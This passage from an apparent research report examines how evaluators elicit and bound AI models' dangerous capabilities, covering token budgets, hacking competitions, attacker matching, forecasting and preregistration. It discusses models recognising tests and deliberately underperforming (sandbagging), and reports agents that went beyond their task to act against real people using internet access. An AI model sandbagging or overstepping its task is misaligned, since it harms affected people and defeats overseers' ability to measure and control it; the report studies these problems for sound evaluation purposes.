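A plateau also doesn't carry over to the next model. According to AISI, a larger token budget rarely changed results on hacking tasks until November 2025, because models got stuck early. An evaluator who had established in mid-2025 that 2 million tokens were enough would soon have needed more.

For teams that cannot afford to look for a plateau, Irregular proposes finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls and then rises as the budget grows, because small budgets produce few successes and very large ones waste money on hopeless runs. The method is good for choosing an economical budget, but it does not find the model's limit, which matters because an attacker determined to break into one particular system may spend well beyond the cheapest point.

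### Nobody outside has done better

Evaluators could instead compare their result with the best anyone else has achieved. Petrov and Volkov tested this idea by opening two hacking competitions to AI agents in March 2025. They proposed that developers or governments pay bounties to outsiders who elicit better performance from a model.

For the first competition, which offered $7,500 in prize money, the organisers picked 20 challenges that they thought AI could solve about half of. They based this estimate on trials with an agent design from the work that had reached 92% on InterCode-CTF. Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges. The agent used in the organisers' trials solved 14, which tied for the lowest score. A design that had greatly improved on earlier results was therefore well behind a few months later.

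Palisade had also entered a second agent, an off-the-shelf coding assistant with a prompt for hacking challenges, which matched the best outsiders' score of 19. A week later, Palisade entered the second competition and solved 5 of 62 challenges, while the best outside agent solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with external machines, and Palisade's harness wasn't built for that. Matching the best outsiders in the first competition was weak evidence of how Palisade would do on slightly different tasks.

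Outside efforts also miss anyone who doesn't take part. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although one such company later entered on its own initiative. Criminals and intelligence agencies have even less reason to show their best work. For biological weapons, an open competition would itself be dangerous, so evaluators would have to rely on a few vetted teams. Comparing results with those of outsiders can therefore expose weak elicitation, but matching them is only modest evidence of strong elicitation.

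### The testers match a particular attacker

Evaluators can't try every elicitation method, and perhaps they don't need to. A developer worried about lone novices, for example, needs to know what the model can do for them. According to AISI, attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Evaluators could describe one attacker in these terms and then give themselves at least the same resources.

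In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the people they represent. If someone publishes a better scaffold that the terrorists can use, the contractors can use it too when they repeat the test. Because the argument compares labour and skill, it is easier to check than a claim about the model's absolute limit.

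The comparison has to include the attacker's circumstances. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts have lasting effects. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can try a hundred times, while someone guessing passwords on a live system may find the account locked after a few attempts. Counting the best of ten tries is reasonable for the first attacker but too generous for the second. Feedback also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmission added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when models were told whether their answers were correct, and 9 when they were not. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack worked, but a novice following laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks.

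Sometimes evaluators cannot safely give agents the tools a real attacker would have. AISI used to give agents internet access in some hacking tests because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents went well beyond their task and used that access to take action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming. AISI was right to do this, but any test that now withholds tools an attacker would have may underestimate what that attacker could do.

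Testers who matched an attacker's capabilities can fall behind when tokens get cheaper, just as they can when scaffolds improve. A criminal group may be able to afford as many tokens next year as only a government can afford this year. A claim that the testers matched an attacker therefore needs a date, and the developer has to repeat the comparison while the model remains available.

### The threshold is still far away

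Evaluators who think their elicitation was imperfect can ask how much better it would have to be to change their conclusion. On OpenAI's virus-shell test, described earlier, Astra would have reached the threshold with a relative improvement of 14%. Wei and colleagues' attacker gained more than 40% in eight hours. That gain was on hacking puzzles with a much weaker model, so the comparison suggests only that a 14% margin is not obviously safe.

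A sounder margin would be based on gains measured on similar tasks. AISI's illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, a team that stopped at 2 million tokens would see a fourfold margin and wrongly conclude that the model could not reach the threshold. For time horizons, the sevenfold change from 2 hours to 14 implies that a twofold or threefold margin would have been too small.

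Past gains may be a poor guide to future ones, because newer models tend to benefit more from large token budgets. AISI estimates that the trend in its hacking time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A margin based on last year's models would probably be too narrow for this year's.

Developers can also change a model after the test. AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. AISI reports that the newer version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Better elicitation of the earlier version might not have revealed this. A margin therefore also has to cover later training, unless the developer repeats the tests on the version it releases.

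### If the model recognises the test

So far we have assumed that the model does its best with whatever it is given. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, means that a model does worse than it could in order to appear less capable. A model can recognise a test and still try its hardest, so evidence of awareness is not proof of underperformance.

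Evaluators can sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test because it mentions being tested in its written reasoning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report such cases and discuss the effect on the results. It warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. A transcript search that finds no mention of testing is therefore weak evidence that the model was unaware of the test.

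Extra tokens, attempts and tools help a model that is trying to complete the task. If the model is aiming for a lower score, they may make no difference, and its score will level off wherever it stops trying, which looks the same on a graph as a real limit. Outside teams may all get the same low result if the model treats their tasks as tests too. For this reason, Redwood Research separates elicitation that bounds what a human attacker could do with a model from elicitation that bounds what the model might do by itself once deployed. A team of excellent hackers could establish the first bound without establishing the second.

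Some underperformance is not strategic. Redwood Research notes that a model may keep an aversion to harmful tasks even after training meant to remove it. A model may also imitate how a person would approach a problem when another approach would suit the model better. General training to be helpful should remove habits that appear across many tasks, but it is less likely to remove underperformance limited to a few important tasks.

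The main remedy is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test, rewarding good performance, and then test it on separate ones. This works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, the people or programs grading it can recognise a better answer, and the training changes the behaviour. The first condition is hard to meet when there are few examples of the dangerous task, and the second becomes harder to meet as models become more capable than the people grading them.

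Evaluators can also look for suspicious patterns, such as a model that solves hard problems but fails easier ones of the same kind, or one that scores below the trend of its predecessors. Neither pattern is conclusive, since progress is often uneven. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

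## What is gained when people record forecasts before seeing results?

Evaluators sometimes check elicitation by comparing a model's score with what they expected. They may reread transcripts of tasks they thought the model would pass, or become suspicious when it scores below the trend of its predecessors. These checks work better if someone recorded the expectation beforehand, because of hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to see it as more predictable than it seemed before and misremember their own predictions. A team whose model scores 30% can sincerely come to believe it had always expected about 30%.

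Scientists judge a result partly by how surprising it is, but they have no regular procedure for recording what people believed before the study. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers systematically collect predictions of results. This differs from preregistering methods, which records how researchers will measure something, not what they expect to find. DellaVigna and his colleagues thought that predictions would make results easier to interpret, improve forecasting and the design of experiments, and reduce the bias against null results (findings of no detectable effect). Recorded predictions can make a null result more interesting by showing that most experts had expected a large effect.

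Recorded forecasts also help readers judge why evaluators rechecked some results and not others. A surprising score deserves extra checks, but whether the evaluators welcome a score should not affect how much they check it. Suppose a developer's tests contain 100 errors, 50 that raised a score and 50 that lowered one, and the team hopes for low scores. If the team corrects 80% of the errors that raised scores and 20% of those that lowered them, 10 that raised scores and 40 that lowered them remain. The remaining errors understate the models' abilities four times as often as they overstate them, even though every correction was right. The team can describe every recheck as a response to a surprise unless it recorded forecasts, which let an outsider count how many surprisingly low scores were also rechecked.

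### Developers who expected AI to speed them up

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which almost everyone's forecast was wrong about the direction of AI's effect on programmers' speed. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

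The trial measured the relative change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | S |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast before each task | −24% |
| The developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
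| Measured result | +19% |

Even after hours of working with AI, the developers believed it had saved them time. If METR had only interviewed them at the end, it would have reported a speedup. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both conditions, so they weren't bad at forecasting in general, but they were wrong about AI's effect on their speed.

The developers' forecasts also improved the measurement. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. A simple comparison of average times gives a 34% slowdown with AI. Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty, which lowered the estimate to 19%.

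Because the slowdown was surprising, the researchers investigated 21 possible explanations and labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by what the developers were doing. They found evidence for five, including the developers' deep familiarity with their projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. They found evidence against six, and the other ten remained unclear. Nobody knows whether they would have investigated a 24% speedup as thoroughly, but the published forecasts at least confirm that the slowdown was unexpected.

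The result applies to 16 people using the tools of early 2025, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. In February, METR (2026) reported a larger follow-up experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

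By then, developers' expectations of AI were affecting who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most, and METR thinks its estimates are likely too low. Recording forecasts for the submitted tasks could not correct this, but METR discovered the problem by asking developers about their expectations.

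METR's staff may have learned from the first trial. When METR (2026) later asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, its own staff gave lower answers than any other group surveyed. METR suspects they were thinking of the first trial's gap between perceived and measured gains.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site that tested whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety classifiers. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three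 core tasks.

While the trial was under way, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey that followed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the success rate of each group in the trial.

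| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The virologists, who know laboratory work best, made the highest forecasts. The idea that a chatbot can't teach someone to do that work seems obvious only in hindsight, and it is too simple an explanation. The planners had expected growing human cells to be difficult because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it. Participants had much more trouble than expected with assembling DNA and producing the virus.

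The forecasts also help identify which results were surprising. The median respondent expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, from 12% to 27%. The trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it does not rule out a doubling. The trial does contradict the predicted success rates. Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, so the true rate in that group is unlikely to be above about 13%, far below the predicted 27%. The tasks were therefore much harder for novices than most respondents thought, and AI did not make up for this. The trial did not settle how much AI multiplies a small chance of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range that includes both no benefit and a doubling.

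Earlier forecasts might have led to a better trial. Active Site chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference it had assumed when planning the trial. If the superforecasters' figures of 8% and 16% had been right, that sample would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. If the forecasts had come before the trial began, rather than after, Active Site could have recruited more people or chosen an easier main measure.

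One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), considers the result very informative, partly because it surprised most of the experts and superforecasters. Before and after respondents learned the result, Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most respondents had been wrong about the trial, but many did not think the result mattered much for the overall risk.

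The respondents also estimated what the outbreak risk would be if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%. Recording these estimates in advance makes it harder to decide, after an alarming result, that the trial was never a good measure of danger.

### A test that models passed years early

Forecasters expected too much of AI in both trials, but too little in another study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), published in 2025. FRI's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The median answer was after 2030, according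 to the abstract of the full study, which has the same title. FRI and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory and underestimated how soon it would answer questions about laboratory work, so evaluators can't correct expert forecasts just by making them all more cautious about AI. A team that records only a general impression, such as "we expect moderate biological ability", would not notice that it had made both errors.

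The median expert in FRI's survey put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. AI has since matched that team, yet the median in Parry and colleagues' later survey was still 0.3% before respondents saw the trial's result. The two surveys had different respondents and defined the event slightly differently, so the comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind about the test. Experts may take a warning sign less seriously once it has appeared, but to find out, FRI would have to ask the original experts the original question again.

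### Forecasts inside capability evaluations

Evaluators sometimes have to make forecasts to design a test, as Active Site did when it chose its sample size. In Petrov and Volkov's first hacking competition, the best agents solved nearly twice as many challenges as the organisers had expected based on trials with their own agent. The error suggested that the organisers' elicitation was weaker than they had thought, which a reader who knew only the scores would have missed.

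Forecasting a company's verdict on a model's risk is less useful than forecasting the model's score on a named test. In December 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would report by December 31, 2025 that an AI system rated High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks before safeguards. Nine forecasters gave a combined probability of 40%, with a range of 25% to 65%. They had to predict both what OpenAI's models could do and how cautiously OpenAI would rate them. As its treatment of Astra shows, OpenAI may rate a model High as a precaution, so a forecaster could be right despite understanding the model poorly.

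Forecasts matter even more when developers use current tests to make claims about future models. A developer might look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to act when it finds them. Barnett and Thiergart list several assumptions behind such a plan. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous abilities, and the gap in training compute between them must be large enough for the developer to notice the precursors before the dangerous abilities arrive. Evaluators must also be able to forecast future abilities accurately from their tests, which a new algorithm could prevent. On the virology test, the median respondent was off by at least five years, so a safety plan that depended on a forecast like that would have left no time to prepare.

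### Whose forecasts deserve the most weight?

A single forecast reveals little about a forecaster's skill, since even a good forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance should be wrong one time in five. Repeated forecasts are more useful. After the 2019 proposal, its supporters built the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post studies and other people predict the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, which had received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

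On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments in these studies, but the average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be large. Academics did slightly better than other people, though expertise in the field of the study did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people were consistently accurate across studies, so a record of past forecasts helps identify people with good judgement.

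The earlier *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) also found that academic rank, citations and field did not improve accuracy. But it found that confidence did predict accuracy to some extent, especially among non-experts. Because the two studies' findings on confidence conflict, evaluators would do better to check a colleague's track record than to rely on how sure they sound. The virologists in the Active Site survey forecast poorly, which fits the findings on expertise, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

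Evaluators can use such records before a test begins. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts to correct for the usual optimism, giving more weight to people who have been accurate before, and using the result to choose a sample size. The usual amount of optimism may differ between social science and AI. Shrinking a predicted benefit from using AI makes sense, but FRI's virology result suggests that shrinking predicted benchmark scores would have made those forecasts worse.

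Completed projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform have a median of 79 forecasts each, according to the World Bank's Development Impact blog. An evaluator with four days of access to a confidential model could not collect that many. But the platform reports that combining even a few forecasts is useful, and five members of a testing team could each write down an expected score in a few minutes. If they did this for every model, the team would know within a year or two whose expectations to trust.

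### Can an expectation bias the result?

Asking evaluators for a forecast might do harm if they then try to prove themselves right. Studies in which many teams analyse the same data offer some evidence on whether beliefs affect findings.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same data on football players and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant relationship. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, the analysts reported at several stages how strong a relationship they expected. Neither these expectations nor the analysts' expertise readily explained why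 their results differed.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reached a different conclusion about immigration research. They studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had stated their views on immigration policy before using the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models (Borjas and Breznau, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, an earlier version of the work). Teams that favoured immigration found more positive effects than teams that opposed it. Other participants also gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side. A critique, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, argues that the study was faulty and could even be read as showing no detectable bias.

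The two studies may not conflict, because the football analysts reported what they thought the data would show, while the immigration researchers reported which policy they wanted. Expectations might have little effect on an analysis even if preferences have a large one. In AI testing, a developer's employee may expect a high score on a hacking test but hope for a low one, which would allow an earlier release. A recorded forecast would reveal only the expectation, so readers would also need to know who employs the evaluators and what depends on the result.

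Neither study tested whether writing a forecast down changes how people work, since all the analysts had to state their beliefs. Evaluators can reduce the risk of this by having different people make the forecasts and judge the results. In the Active Site trial, an outside panel made the forecasts, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

It is harder to keep a forecast from influencing the result during elicitation, where the same few people often choose the prompts, read the transcripts and decide when to stop. A team that predicted 30% may stop improving its scaffold when the score reaches 30%, because nothing seems wrong. The forecast would then look accurate partly because the team had acted on it. To prevent this, the team could decide before the first run how much elicitation work to do, and do all of it even if the early scores match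 the forecast.

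## What have other sciences learned about disclosing researchers' choices?

In psychology, as in AI evaluation, the same few people often design a study, look at early results and decide when to stop. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom" and showed how badly they can mislead when nobody reports them.

In one of their demonstrations, students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.040. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is really no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05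 or less. The experiment therefore produced a statistically significant result for an impossible effect, that hearing the song made people younger.

The first write-up used real data and standard statistics, but it mentioned only 20 students and two songs. The full account includes 34 students, a third song, a dozen questions and a check of the results after every ten or so participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

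Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 experiments, normally with two groups of 20 drawn from the same population, so that any significant difference was a false positive. They counted how often a researcher could find one by leaving certain choices open:

| Choices left open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first test fails | 7.7% |
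| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Leaving all four choices open produces a false positive about as often as running 18 independent tests and reporting any that succeeds.

Simmons and colleagues proposed rules that leave these choices to researchers but require them to disclose what they chose. Before collecting data, authors must decide when they will stop, and they must report that rule. They must collect at least 20 observations per group or justify a smaller number, and list every variable and experimental condition. If they exclude observations or make a statistical adjustment, they must also report the result without it. Simmons and colleagues recommend including the word "only" in such lists, as in "participants reported only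 their age and gender", because an author who then leaves something out has made a false statement. They also ask reviewers to tolerate messier results, since authors who expect to be punished for imperfections have a reason to hide them. The rules can't prevent lying or reveal studies that were never published.

A researcher can mislead without trying many tests. Some researchers fix choices such as whom to exclude before they see the data, while others try many versions of an analysis and report the best. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) say they think most researchers run a single analysis, but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.

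Their example is a study of whether Democrats do better on maths problems about health care and Republicans on problems about the military. A researcher who finds the pattern only among men can argue that men are more ideological, and one who finds it only among women can argue that women may be more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one test in good faith, but the p-value is too low because it ignores the tests they would have run on different data. An AI evaluator who reads transcripts and discards a run as broken after seeing its score faces the same problem. The problem matters most when effects are small and measurements are noisy, so a score just below a threshold deserves more suspicion than one far from it.

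### What preregistration changed

By 2018, the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn were putting more weight on preregistration. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they wrote that the integrity of experimental psychology depends on disclosure and shared data, but especially on preregistered analyses. Preregistration in its modern form began in the 1970s at a journal of parapsychology, whose editor wanted more rigorous experiments, according to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023).

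In medicine, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, which meant declaring a main outcome in advance.

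Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate could have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin say their data cannot show that registration caused the drop. Every later trial was registered in advance and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. The share of trials using placebos was about the same (60% before and 64% after), so Kaplan and Irvin could discount the explanation that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective treatments. But they could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for new treatments to add. The Institute had also become directly involved in running most of the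 trials.

Psychology has a stricter form of preregistration, the registered report. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports may explain the gap. But researchers choose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

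Preregistration without a promise of publication has a weaker record. A comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered found almost identical shares of positive results, at 69% and 68%. The percentages are based on many results per paper, so they are not comparable with Scheel and colleagues' figures. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. Still, the contrast with Scheel and colleagues' findings suggests that writing a plan may do less to change results than removing the reward for positive results.

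### Where disclosure failed

A plan helps readers only if someone compares it with the published paper. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, did this for 67 trials newly published in five leading medical journals. All five journals endorsed a guideline that authors should report the outcomes they specified in advance and explain any changes. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them as new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

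Psychologists have not done much better at disclosing their choices. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked papers that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Every study departed from its plan, and all but one left at least one departure partly or wholly undisclosed. In another group of psychology studies whose original questionnaires were available, about 40% of the papers left out some experimental conditions and about 70% left out some outcomes. Reported effects were about twice as large as unreported ones.

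Many of these omissions were probably innocent, since plans change for good reasons and journals limit space. But readers could not have distinguished them from self-serving ones. The COMPare team could find the switches because the trials had registry entries or protocols to check against. If an AI developer drops an embarrassing benchmark from its system card, readers have no such record to check unless the developer has already published a list of the tests it planned to run.

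### Two fields that require stated assumptions

Asking evaluators to state a prior might make the problem of hidden flexibility worse. Simmons and colleagues rejected Bayesian statistics as a remedy partly because choosing a prior gives researchers one more thing to adjust. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this by expecting companies to specify and justify the prior before the trial, and to show how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors. It issued guidance for medical devices in 2010 and draft guidance for drugs and biological products in January 2026.

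For example, suppose a device worked for 24 of 40 patients in an earlier study and for 16 of 20 in a new trial. The estimated success rate is 67% if the company counts the earlier patients in full, 70% if it gives them half weight, and 80% if it ignores them. If the regulator requires 75%, approval depends on how relevant the old study is, and everyone can see that this is the question to debate.

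US intelligence analysts have a similar duty for assumptions that nobody can express as a distribution. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires them to distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. They must explain any assumption that an argument depends on and what would follow if it were wrong. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. Under such a rule, an AI evaluator who wrote that elicitation was adequate would also have to say how the verdict would be affected if it was not.

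Neither practice guarantees a good assumption. But the FDA's reviewers can object to a prior before a trial starts, whereas readers of a journal usually learn about a questionable choice after publication, if at all. Outsiders have little way of knowing how well analysts follow Directive 203, because most of their reports are secret.

### The debate in language-model research

Researchers who study language models rarely preregister. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found only four papers that mentioned the practice in the main archive of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. They proposed lists of questions about hypotheses, measurements, data and analysis for researchers to answer before starting. For example, researchers would write down what kinds of mistakes they expected a system to make before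 examining its mistakes. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that people always have such expectations, and that stating them makes surprises easier to recognise.

They accept that many good ideas come from looking at the data, as Gelman and Loken had said of their own work. They suggest exploring freely and then confirming the finding in a preregistered study, perhaps with a new test set. They also think preregistration adds little work, although they concede that plans will have gaps and that a dishonest researcher can "preregister" a finished study.

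Søgaard and colleagues present the case against preregistration in a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Most NLP papers reuse public datasets, so a researcher can look at the data first and register afterwards. People who have publicly committed to a hypothesis may also defend it harder, which could make them more tempted to adjust an analysis until it works. And a field that insists on fewer false positives will miss more true discoveries, which is a bad result where mistakes do little harm and others quickly correct them. Søgaard and colleagues would therefore require preregistration only for confirmatory research in areas where society can tolerate little risk, such as medical or legal systems.

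Dangerous capability evaluations seem to meet that condition. The objection about looking first applies more to developers than to outside evaluators. A developer can test snapshots of a model throughout training, so by the time it files a plan, it may already know roughly how the model will score. An outside evaluator who files a plan before receiving access has not had that chance.

Two papers from June 2026 discuss preregistration for experiments on AI models. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) covers studies that use AI agents as participants, for instance in economic games. Rerunning such a study with a new prompt takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can try many versions without leaving a record. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Depending on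 the model, the prompt and other reasonable choices, the agents showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers report exact model versions, verbatim prompts and limits on computing budget. They also report how many prompts and models they tried before registering, since they may have kept a prompt after 15 rounds of testing because it gave the desired answer. Researchers can adapt their plans if they state the rule in advance, such as giving the model more context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%. Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can keep trying versions until one works and readers will never see the search. Sharing code is not enough, because rerunning published code reproduces only the version that the researchers chose to publish. Vaccaro is too optimistic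 about preregistration's record so far, though. The paper says preregistered studies tend to report more null results, but the matched comparison in psychology found no such difference.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent researchers from seeing their final results before they preregister. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it along with criteria for eligible future models, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. In the paper's study, the median wait for an eligible model would have been about ten days.

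They tried this on two tasks that they knew had no effect to find. In one, models had to spot AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models had to pick which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, though neither day was systematically lower. Across 11 combinations of prompts and settings, they found cases where a model produced a false effect and checked whether the same combination produced one on the next model. The false effect did not recur in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. In their own preregistered run, it did not recur in 6 of 7 cases.

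These rates are less impressive than they look. In the food-diary task, a result counted as a false effect if a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, usually over 100 pairs, and about a quarter of all usable results met that threshold. A combination that had succeeded on one model therefore did about as well on the next as one picked at random. The protocol removed the advantage of searching, as intended, but the lenient threshold still let chance produce false effects. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would have required 59%. They also tested only two-way classification, which is very different from a long hacking task.

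### Why the lesson partly reverses for dangerous capabilities

Journals reward positive findings, so reformers in psychology and medicine mostly try to stop researchers from finding effects that aren't there. But a developer that wants to release a model may prefer a null result (no sign of a dangerous capability). The choices to watch are therefore those that make a test less likely to detect one, such as weak prompts, a small token budget or a narrow set of threats.

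Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and each of five setups has an independent 50% chance of revealing it. A team that picks one setup in advance and reports its result will miss the capability 50% of the time. A team that runs all five will miss it 3% of the time if it reports the best result and 97% of the time if it reports the worst. In psychology, reporting the best of five attempts would be misconduct or close to it. But because an attacker would also keep whatever worked, it is good practice in a capability evaluation, provided the team confirms the result on fresh tasks.

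Søgaard and colleagues, writing about a different subject, point out that a researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting in which it does, but can show that it doesn't help only by ruling out every setting. A developer that reports no dangerous capability is making the second kind of claim, which is much harder to prove, and its incentives may favour making it too early.

Copying preregistration unchanged could therefore do harm. A team that fixed its prompts in advance could not repair one that the model misunderstood, and would be protected only against fishing for a high score, which was never the main worry. Thomas and colleagues found that a setup which works on one model often fails on the next. This helps with the statistical problem but makes elicitation harder, since a scaffold tuned on last year's model may not bring out the abilities of this year's. A useful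 plan would commit evaluators to a minimum amount of effort and a minimum list of threats, and leave them free to do more.

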